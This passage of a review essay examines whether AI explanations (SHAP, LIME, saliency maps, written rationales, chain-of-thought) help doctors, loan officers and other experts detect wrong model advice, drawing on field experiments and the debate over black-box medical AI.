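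The prediction usually matters more for accuracy than the explanation, with some exceptions, such as explanations that mark a finding on the image. Rosenbacke describes an experiment with 223 physicians in which marks on chest X-rays made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but had no clear effect on radiologists. Marks also seemed to help in the brain-scan experiment by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues. A mark can show a doctor something they had overlooked, which a written explanation may not do, and radiologists are less likely to have overlooked it.

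None of these experiments shows that explanations make clinicians better at catching wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues measured this most directly, by counting how often participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. Participants did this for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the explanations in these experiments support the model's answer whether or not it is right. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

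## What happens when lenders and advisers can question the model?

In at least one field experiment, loan officers used a model's explanations to identify its mistakes, which clinicians have mostly failed to do. Tian Lu of Arizona State University published the experiment in *Management Science* as *The Power of Disagreement*. The university describes the same experiment as a test of encouraging officers to question the model, but Lu varied whether they could see the main factors behind each recommendation.

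Officers who saw the factors did not overrule the model much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. The model was highly accurate, so following it was usually right, and the gains came from a small number of cases. Officers were more likely to disagree when the model's factors seemed inconsistent, as they might if it recommended refusing a loan while most of the factors it listed favoured the applicant. Those disagreements were much more likely than others to improve the decision, but disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

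The officers also refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted. Lu counts this as a gain in fairness, because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. This helps creditworthy applicants as a whole, which is different from treating men and women, or ethnic groups, more equally. Lu's interview with the university gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

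Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment that did look at gender. Working with a large Asian microloan company, they varied how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether evaluators saw the model's explanations. Evaluators made the best decisions when they had both plenty of information and the explanations, and this combination also reduced gender bias. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider their first view and notice patterns they had overlooked. An explanation is probably of little use to an evaluator who has few other facts to compare it with.

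People without lending experience may not get the same benefit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study of loan decisions that required no lending expertise. Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on the applicant's features, and 70.9% with one that predicted how the loan would turn out. Perhaps it takes experience to notice that a model's reasons don't fit the applicant, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

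### What the Zhejiang officers added

At the small-business lender in Zhejiang, loan officers made decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer set higher rates to make up for high risk. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of borrowers, for whom soft information probably matters more.

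A simple comparison of the three periods would be misleading because the market and the borrowers changed along with the method, and the company hired new officers from other financial institutions. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each officer's decision with the AI's recommendation for the same loan, using 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The company assigns applications to officers at random, so no officer could pick the easy ones.

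The officers can override any of the AI's recommendations, but they mostly do so in the borrower's favour. They rarely refuse a loan the AI has approved, although they change its terms, and they sometimes approve applicants the AI would refuse. They lend more than the AI recommends, at lower rates, and keep the credit open for about 25 months on average, compared with the AI's recommendation of about 17.

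Most of the extra profit that Chen and colleagues credit to the officers comes from larger loans. A company that lends more usually earns more if its borrowers repay, so the extra profit is weak evidence that the officers judged risk better than the AI.

The study cannot show how the officers affected defaults, because the company usually recovers at least the principal even when a loan is in default, which it defines as having a payment more than 10 days late. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, and the company sues if that fails. China does not allow personal bankruptcy. Chen and colleagues also did not compare how officers treated men and women.

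Chen and colleagues measured the gain from each override as the profit on the officer's terms minus the estimated profit on the AI's terms, divided by the amount lent. The average gain was only 0.21%. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme values, the results ranged from a loss of 23.6% to a gain of 11.4%.

Officers did better when they had information the AI lacked. The result was 0.46 percentage points higher when an officer's notes mentioned support from the borrower's family, and 0.44 points higher when they explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. In one case, the borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. In another, debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished, and a model may record such a rise without the reason for it.

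The result was 0.48 points lower when officers asked the borrower for hard data that the AI had already processed, and 1.47 points lower when the borrower also had loans from other institutions, the largest effect in the study. Chen and colleagues treat both as signs of algorithm aversion, because a model is better than a person at combining many figures. But officers may find complicated finances difficult, whatever they think of the AI.

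The evidence that private information helps is stronger than the evidence that asking for the same data again hurts. When the researchers put all the factors into one analysis, the effects of family support and of explaining lawsuits or cash flow remained, but the effect of asking again shrank to 0.20 points and could easily have been due to chance. All of these effects are small compared with the variation between loans, and the factors that Chen and colleagues tested separately left about 98% of that variation unexplained.

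A field experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier gives a business customer time to pay, supports the same idea. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of the lenders more freedom to depart from an automated system's recommendations. Those lenders reduced their credit risk more, especially with private clients that had no social media accounts. The system probably has less information about such clients, so a person can add more.

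### Bankers who knew only what the model knew

A German experiment examined decisions in which the expert has the final say but no private information. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of the country's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. It predicted default from seven facts, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing, and was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data.

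Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed 10 loans each, drawn from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts as the model. For each loan, they rated the risk on a seven-level scale and advised customers whether to invest, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk rating. The researchers withheld the model's advice on whether to invest so that the bankers could not copy it. They then picked one initial and one final recommendation from each banker at random and paid 10 euros for each correct one.

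The bankers moved towards the model's rating after seeing it, but their final advice still differed from the model's on 30% of loans. Their final advice was on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise quality. This is a fair description because the difference was not statistically significant, but 27 bankers are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

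These figures also give a rough idea of how good the overrides were. The bankers made 270 final recommendations, and about 81 of them went against the model. Because the advice was either to invest or not, either the banker or the model was right in each of those cases. If the bankers had about 8 fewer right answers than the model, they were right in roughly 36 or 37 of the disagreements, or about 45%. This is better than overriding at random, but below the 50% needed to match the model's accuracy.

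That is about what one would expect from people who saw the same seven facts as the model. They might have beaten it by interpreting those facts better, but they took only about 10 minutes on average to complete their recommendations. The Zhejiang officers, by contrast, can question each applicant. A bank that wants its advisers to improve on a model may need to let them learn something new about the borrower.

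### Why customers followed the banker

The bank's customers were more willing to follow the advice when a banker had helped produce it. The researchers approached customers in two branches and gave them money to invest in 10 of the loans. Each customer first decided alone, then decided again after receiving advice. One group received advice from the AI, a second received advice from a banker working with the AI, and a third received the joint advice with a label that attributed it to a banker and did not mention the AI.

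Customers' final decisions matched the joint advice more closely than the AI's advice, especially for riskier loans, and they ended up with more money. The joint advice was no more accurate than the AI's, as each was right on 7 of the 10 loans. Customers gained because they followed reasonably good advice more often.

The customers did not follow the joint advice significantly more than the same advice from a banker alone, so they do not seem to have believed that a banker and an AI would make better predictions together. The comparison is imperfect because only the customers who knew about the AI saw a figure for its accuracy, but an online follow-up experiment also suggested this. The banker's involvement worked mainly by making people feel more comfortable with the advice.

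A banker who adds nothing to a model's accuracy can still make customers more likely to act on its advice. Customers who hear that a banker has reviewed a recommendation may reasonably assume that the review improved it. Their greater willingness to act should worry a bank as much as it pleases it, because they will lose more money if the model is wrong.

### Equity analysts and portfolio managers

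There is much less evidence on equity analysts than on lending. Chen and colleagues summarise work by Cao and colleagues, who built an AI analyst and then added human analysts' forecasts to its inputs. The human forecasts helped most for companies with rarely traded shares, many intangible assets, volatile earnings or a high risk of financial distress. A good analyst may know things about such companies that do not appear in the accounts. But the AI made the final forecast, so the study provides little evidence on whether analysts can tell when to overrule an AI.

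Chen and colleagues cite another study, which used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to show that analysts had built language models into their work and that this affected their forecasts. Neither study recorded whether an analyst accepted or rejected a particular recommendation, and neither concerned portfolio managers. The savings-bank experiment is closer to the question, but its bankers were judging personal loans, so it is partly a study of lending.

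Portfolio managers may not behave like loan officers. Like loan officers, they may have private information, such as an impression from meeting a company's directors. But other investors may know the same thing, and the share price may then already reflect it. A loan officer who learns that a borrower's son will help pay the interest is not competing with other investors who may know it too.

### Using private information takes an explanation

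An expert who has information the model lacks may not be able to use it without knowing why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model rates an applicant as high risk, and the loan officer knows that the applicant spent a two-year gap in employment earning a professional certificate. The officer has a good reason to discount the rating if the gap caused it, but the certificate matters much less if the cause was large debts.

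An invented example shows how much the explanation can help. Suppose 100 such applicants all have a certificate and a high-risk rating. The gap caused the rating for 50, of whom 40 would repay. Debts caused it for the other 50, of whom 15 would repay. An officer who cannot see the cause does best by approving everyone, and makes 55 correct decisions. An officer who can see it approves the first group and refuses the second, and makes 75 correct decisions (40 approvals and 35 refusals). The explanation would be less useful to an officer who did not know about the certificates, because that officer would have less reason to treat the two groups differently.

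People don't seem to realise that knowing more about a borrower can make an explanation of a model's rating more useful. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants predict whether a borrower whom an AI had rated high risk had repaid a loan. They first stated how much they would pay to learn whether an employment gap had caused the rating, and then found out for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a certificate. Knowing this made the explanation more useful, but the amount they would pay for it fell by 25.6%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

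Participants may have felt that the news about the certificate had already answered the question. After a short tutorial explained the reasoning, the amount they would pay rose by 23.7% instead. If professionals make the same mistake, correcting it should take little effort.

It is not known whether they do. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 1,000 to 1,600 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An experienced loan officer who has often seen a harmless fact distort a score might value the explanation more than these participants would.

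### How explanations change what lenders believe

An officer who reads explanations every day may start to use the model's logic in their own thinking. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) tested this with LIME explanations, which typically use coloured bars to show what counts for or against the prediction.

Participants in this online experiment acted as investors. Each started a round with 10 units of money, saw up to 10 personal characteristics of a borrower, and decided whether to invest. Keeping the money left them with 10 units, while investing it left them with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Investing therefore earned more on average than keeping the money only if the chance of repayment was above 50%.

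Participants in the experiment first made investments without help and then reported which characteristics they thought mattered most. Next, they invested with the help of an AI that showed everyone its predictions but showed only some participants LIME explanations. Finally, they reported their beliefs again and made more investments. Comparing the two groups before, during and after their use of the AI let the researchers separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

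Participants who saw explanations moved the weight they gave each characteristic closer to the AI's. Their beliefs about which characteristics mattered also changed, but unevenly. Bauer and colleagues interpret this pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and dismiss evidence that does not. Participants' trust in the AI's accuracy also affected how much their beliefs changed.

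The last round of investments tested whether the effects of explanations carried over into later decisions. Bauer and colleagues conclude that explanations change how people think about borrowers, not just their immediate decisions. The changed beliefs are the strongest evidence for this. A loan officer who had come to believe that an applicant's occupation matters more than income would be unlikely to forget it when the AI was switched off.

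A new loan officer could learn a lot from a good model, but would also become less independent of it. An officer who has learned to weigh factors as the model does will tend to agree with it for the same reasons, even when those reasons are wrong. Private facts about the borrower would still help, but the officer's general judgement would no longer be much of a check on the model.

Confirmation bias is also a problem when an explanation includes characteristics such as age or gender. An officer who already suspects that young men don't repay may take a single explanation that counts youth against an applicant as confirmation. Bauer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping sensitive personal information out of explanation systems. But officers can't object to a model's use of race or gender if they don't know about it.

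### Why people avoid explanations

Chan's main experiment tested whether people object. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their answers could determine who received real, interest-free loans of $10,000. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

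The planned sample was 2,500 participants, again from Prolific. Half would receive a fixed bonus and half a bonus that depended on repayment. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, the fixed bonus was $0.50 and the repayment-based bonus was $1.00.

When an explanation showed that race and gender had added to the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to give up the AI's profitable recommendation and treat the two borrowers equally. This was a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies that the share who did so rose from about 18% to about 26%, while most participants still followed the AI.

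Those who changed their decision apparently thought the AI might be right about the risk but that it was wrong to act on its prediction. The effect stayed the same when Chan accounted for participants' estimates of future repayment, which they had a financial reason to get right. An override like this doesn't fit the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends only on whether a recommendation is correct. A researcher who scored these decisions by profit would count them as mistakes.

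About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the scores, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. That difference was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to fairness.

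The gap nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, so saving time can't fully explain it. Chan describes the behaviour as consistent with wilful ignorance, in which people avoid learning something that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. But more than half of all participants skipped the explanation, far more than an 8.8-point gap can account for, and many of them probably weren't interested.

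People who chose not to look were still blamed. In another part of the experiment, participants could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. They cut the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation by an average of 13.3%. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating.

The effect in a bank could be larger or smaller, because a loan officer's salary is a much bigger incentive than a dollar, and managers and auditors may ask what the officer knew. Where the law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, someone eventually has to read the explanation, though possibly only after the decision.

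### Incentives at the Zhejiang lender

Halfway through the period that Chen and colleagues studied, the Zhejiang company began evaluating officers explicitly on the quality of their loans. For the periods before and after the change, the table shows how several circumstances were associated with the difference between the officers' results and the AI's, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
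|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer's notes discuss the business's prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Officer asks for data the AI already has | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Officers seem to have made better use of private information once the quality of their loans counted. They also lost less money on borrowers from their own hometown, which suggests they did fewer favours. This is the closest the study comes to a result about fairness, because giving better terms to people from home means treating other applicants worse.

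But some problems grew. Asking for data that the AI already had became more costly, although that change could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Decisions made in the busiest hours became clearly worse. Officers who feared blame for a bad loan may have tried harder to find problems themselves, even when they were tired or the AI was better placed to find them. The study has no comparison company, so another change in mid-2024 might also explain these results.

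Officers also remained under pressure to approve loans. A large screen in their meeting room shows approvals as they happen, so everyone can see who is behind. Officers who were behind added less value than others before July, and less still afterwards. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of American-style car lending in which human underwriters did worse than a machine. This was partly because they had a motive to underprice loans to win business, which an explanation of the borrower's risk would not remove.

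## What kind of stated grounds lets an expert detect an error?

The loan officers in Lu's field experiment made some of their best overrides when the factors the model listed did not fit its recommendation. Such a mismatch is a useful warning if it occurs more often with wrong recommendations than with right ones. More generally, the grounds a system states for its advice help an expert detect errors only if they tend to look different when the advice is wrong.

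Odds make it easy to see how much difference the grounds make. If a model is right 80% of the time, the odds that any one recommendation is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. An expert who then sees something relevant, such as a convincing rationale, can update the odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of right recommendations that have it / share of wrong recommendations that have it)

Suppose 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones come with a plausible rationale. Seeing a plausible rationale then raises the odds that a recommendation is right from 4:1 to 4.5:1 (4 × 0.9/0.8), a probability of about 82%. Now suppose the expert can run a check, such as looking for a cited payment in the applicant's bank statement, that 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones pass. A pass raises the odds from 4:1 to 12:1 (4 × 0.9/0.3), a probability of about 92%.

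| What the expert looks for | Chance the recommendation is right if it is there | Chance the recommendation is right if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible rationale | 82% | 67% |
| Passed check | 92% | 36% |

The last column matters most for catching errors. A recommendation that fails the check is probably wrong. Of 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 14 wrong ones and 8 right ones would fail, so overriding all 22 would raise the number of right answers from 80 to 86. But a recommendation with an implausible rationale is still right two times out of three. Overriding every such recommendation would correct 4 errors and introduce 8, so an expert with no other evidence would do better to ignore the rationale.

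When a model is more accurate, a recommendation that fails even a good check is less likely to be wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a recommendation that fails the same check is still right about 73% of the time. The failed check is a reason to look further, but usually not to do the opposite of what the model recommends. A surgeon might reasonably stop cutting on much weaker evidence, because a pause does so little harm.

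These percentages are illustrative, but a hospital or bank could measure its own. It could show staff the grounds for past recommendations whose outcomes it knows, and count how often they find the wrong recommendations convincing.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. In lending, for example, an officer can check the facts behind a prediction, such as whether a payment was late, but no document shows whether the applicant will repay the next loan.

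### How software attributes a prediction to its inputs

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the players.

Suppose a lending model has only two inputs, late payments and length of trading history. Its average estimate of default risk is 10%, but its estimate for this applicant is 34%. SHAP divides the 24-percentage-point difference between the two inputs. The software first keeps only some of the applicant's real values, fills in the rest with values from other applicants, and averages the model's outputs.

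| The applicant's real values used | Model's average output |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Late payments only | 20% |
| Trading history only | 16% |
| Both | 34% |

The software then adds the real values one at a time, in every possible order. Late payments add 10 points if they come first (from 10% to 20%) and 18 if they come second (from 16% to 34%), for an average of 14. Trading history adds 6 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, for an average of 10. The officer sees a bar of 14 points for late payments and one of 10 for trading history, which together make up the 24.

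The bars don't show how the two inputs interact. Separately, the inputs would add 10 and 6 points, or 16 in all. The other 8 points arise only when an applicant has both problems, and SHAP splits those points equally between them. Ten inputs already have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for a model with thousands of variables, like the one in Zhejiang, software has to use shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

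This calculation doesn't depend on whether the applicant repays, so two applicants with the same data get the same bars even if only one defaults. The bars would also describe the model accurately if the late payments belonged to another customer with the same name. An officer could catch that mistake by asking the applicant about the late payments, and the chart would help by showing that they mattered. But the evidence of an error would come from the applicant's answer, because the chart would look the same either way. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, where they write that explaining why a model produced a number "does not establish that the number is correct".

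LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's case, perhaps with one late payment fewer or a trading history one year longer, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's outputs from a weighted sum of the inputs, prioritizing accuracy on the copies closest to the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation. They can depend on how the software alters the copies, which has nothing to do with the applicant. Magouliotis and colleagues warn that such explanations can be unstable, giving the same patient different attributions.

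Software can make a saliency map by covering patches of the picture in turn, or by calculating how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then colours the patches or pixels with the largest effect. If a model mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, either kind of map will probably highlight the duct, just as it would if the label were right. A map is more useful when the model has relied on something irrelevant, such as the tip of an instrument, because the surgeon can see that the colours are in the wrong place.

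An attribution can also be wrong about the model itself. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) tested this by giving language models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. If a model's answer matched the document, the model had presumably used it, and a good explanation should highlight the relevant words. Widely used methods that work like the pixel calculation often failed to highlight them. The results of every method tested also depended on where the relevant passage appeared in the text. These tests involved text, so they don't show how often a saliency map of a surgical picture would be wrong.

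### When explanations disagree

Two methods of explaining a model's output can disagree even when both work correctly. Suppose a lending model adds 14 points of risk for anyone with three or more late payments, and an applicant has nine. SHAP compares this applicant with others, most of whom paid on time, and attributes a large part of the risk score to late payments. LIME tests slightly altered copies of the applicant. If those copies all have eight, nine or ten late payments, the differences don't affect the model's output, so LIME gives late payments no weight. A loan officer who has to record a reason for refusing the loan would therefore record a different one depending on which method the lender's software uses.

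Explanation methods can disagree about why a model made a prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered it in their daily work. Dickerson and Schwarzschild (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, note that users then have little basis for deciding which explanation to trust, if any. They propose training models so that the methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but a prediction can still be wrong when the methods agree on why the model made it.

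Intensive care clinicians seem less troubled than data scientists when explanation methods disagree. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early-warning system. For each of two patients, they saw two lists of the three main factors behind the prediction, one from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of the first method's list but missing from the second's. For the other, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

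The clinicians mostly did not mind these differences, provided the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient or weigh it against everything else they knew. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. But three wanted the tool to avoid ambiguous factors, and one of them said information out of context might only make a doctor less certain.

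This tolerance is sensible for an alert, because clinicians usually respond by examining the patient, which gives them new evidence, so a poor explanation does little harm. Ignoring conflicting reasons for an operation or a refusal of credit would be riskier, because the next step may be hard to reverse. The researchers also chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, but a nurse who receives an alert doesn't know whether it is accurate. The interviews therefore don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

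*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which many participants did not notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Such a contradiction should lower an expert's confidence in the model, but it does so only if the expert is prepared to believe that the model is wrong.

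### Written rationales and displayed reasoning

A fluent explanation is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and it may have little to do with how the answer came about. In the skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V wrote the rationales without access to the workings of the model that made the diagnoses, so its text could only be a plausible justification.

Displayed reasoning, or chain of thought, is more plausibly an explanation, because the model generates it before the answer and then uses it as part of the input for the answer. A step in the text can therefore influence the answer, but doesn't necessarily do so. Lack and colleagues cite several studies in which the displayed steps did not reflect the process that produced the answer. Users also often don't see the full text, since some products show only a summary, which may come from a smaller model, or a label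 such as "evaluating".

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by altering the question or a reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes. If they change a supposedly decisive step and the answer stays the same, the step probably wasn't decisive. They can also try to remove from the model a piece of knowledge that the reasoning mentions. Sun trained three language models to do better on such tests, using six measures. Training a model to improve on one measure that relied on altering the text usually did not improve its results on the others of that type. A vendor that advertises faithful reasoning should therefore have to say which test it used.

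Readers may also prefer the less faithful explanation. Sun compared two ways of generating explanations of why a fact-checking model was uncertain. The one that kept closer to the passages that had influenced the model scored higher for faithfulness, but raters found the other more helpful, perhaps because isolated fragments of text are hard to follow. A developer who chooses between explanations by asking users which they like could pick the one that describes the model less accurately.

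Lack and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer may not stop the reader from accepting that answer. They conclude that developers should discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. This goes further than the evidence, since their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice.

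Like cited evidence, a model's stated reasoning can help when it includes a claim the expert can check. If it mentions a lawsuit, for example, a loan officer can look up the case, which the court may since have dismissed. A general remark about elevated sector risk gives the officer nothing to look up. Stated reasoning is therefore most useful as a list of claims to investigate, though investigating them takes effort.

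### Whether people look at the evidence

Explanations can draw an expert's attention away from what they need to inspect. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 ward managers and assistant managers and four nurses at a German hospital. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses while deciding whether to accept a system's suggested changes to a shift plan, such as replacing an early shift with a day off. They saw six suggestions without reasons and six with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

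With the reasons on screen, participants spent a median of 63.5% of their viewing time on the plan, compared with 71.2% without them, and 23.7% on the suggestions, compared with 18.8%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. Participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.50) as without (4.44). Part of the shift must be due to the extra text. The researchers also did not report whether participants caught bad suggestions, so it isn't clear that looking less at the plan did any harm. But the plan is where a manager would notice that a suggested day off leaves a shift without its most experienced nurse.

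The same participants had trouble reading a display meant to show when forecasts were unreliable. A shaded band around each forecast was wider on days when the forecast was less certain, and a button opened a short explanation of how to read it. On questions about which days needed a change of staffing, participants' average F1 score was at least 0.94 with every version of the display. When they first used the bands, they scored only 0.38 on finding the days when the forecast of care demand was most certain and 0.31 on finding the days when the forecast of absences was least certain.

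Members of the public also read less of the underlying evidence when they have an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 online workers who were not chosen for fact-checking expertise. Each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

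Of the participants without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of uncertainty. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right or wrong verdicts, so reading less did not clearly hurt them. Some may have learned enough from the explanation and one document. Others used explanations and documents together, and one wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

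The online participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. In the odds test, a participant's acceptance would double the odds that a verdict was right, while a surgeon's acceptance in the still-frame experiment would raise the odds that an overlay was right by only about a quarter. The comparison is unfair to the surgeons because they had no documents to consult, and checking a claim against a document is easier than checking a duct against a picture. The online participants could also choose more research without having to do any.

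People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Sun's thesis, which reprints the experiment, describes this as a link with self-reported reliance, but the questionnaire measured trust, not whether people followed the AI. The correlations are small, and their cause is unclear. People may have turned to the evidence because they distrusted the AI, or they may have come to distrust it after using the evidence, especially since half of the verdicts were wrong.

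People seem much more likely to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. But people can also trust evidence for bad reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a precise-looking figure from unaudited accounts.

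People can also mistake agreement between parts of a system for evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. All had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. An AI gave them an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and specifications. Half of the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Three independent car experts had decided the correct answers.

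Seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. They accepted 74.7% of its right verdicts, up from 69.8%, and overrode 35.8% of its wrong ones, down from 41.9%. The whole effect came from cars whose photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, where overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference.

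The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right, and participants should have ignored it. They couldn't have known this, because nobody told them what agreement meant or whether their answers were right. In a real system, conflict between two sources of data might well be a sign of error, but the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it.

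Participants may have treated the two verdicts as independent opinions, although the same language model produced both. If two checks are independent, their effects multiply. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, one pass on the earlier check would give 12 to 1, and a second, independent pass would give 36 to 1. But two answers from one model can share the same mistake, so the second may add almost nothing. A lender that buys two scores based on the same credit file has a similar problem.

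Some participants also saw written explanations, which raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without clearly changing how often people overrode wrong advice. Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

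### Must the expert know why?

Magouliotis and colleagues, who work in heart surgery, write that a surgeon "cannot reasonably act on a risk estimate that cannot be interrogated". The estimate may determine whether a patient gets an operation, and the surgeon has to discuss it with the patient and with colleagues. When the team can see what drove the estimate, someone may notice that the model relied on an old test result or gave weight to something implausible. This works as a check only if someone on the team knows enough to dispute the estimate.

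A surgeon can question an estimate thoroughly and still be misled by it. EuroSCORE II, an established score for the risk of death after heart surgery, has a transparent list of variables, yet it substantially underestimates deaths among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta close to the heart. Finding this error requires comparing the predictions with what happened to many such patients, because questioning one patient's score would not reveal it.

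Magouliotis and colleagues agree that explanation should add to testing, never replace it. In their own field, heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models now routinely report SHAP values. But of six representative studies in the review, only two reported whether the predicted risks matched the observed rates, and only one tested its model at outside hospitals.

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine often uses treatments without knowing why they work. As *The Deception of Certainty* recounts the argument, doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without understanding how they worked, while other treatments were based on persuasive theories that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful evidence that something works is more reliable than an explanation of why it should. On this view,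 a hospital should ask how well a model works and for which patients, just as it would for a drug.

Some of London's critics argue that doctors owe patients more than reliability. Berman Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a decision give less respectful and effective care, even if the model is reliable. Chan would allow unexplained models only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose answers the doctor can confirm independently. *“Just” accuracy?* similarly argues that fairness requires an explanation of who gets scarce medical resources. Better accuracy can't answer these arguments because they concern what doctors owe people. Blackman reviewed both sides of the debate in 2025 and found a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

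The comparison with drugs also has a gap. Doctors who prescribe lithium may not know why it works, but they measure its level in the patient's blood and watch for signs of poisoning. They can therefore find out that something is going wrong in one patient, whatever the trials showed on average. An unexplained model may offer no such warning. London could accept this without giving up the main argument, because a blood test doesn't explain how lithium works. The doctor needs some way to check the individual case, and an explanation is only one possible way to do that.

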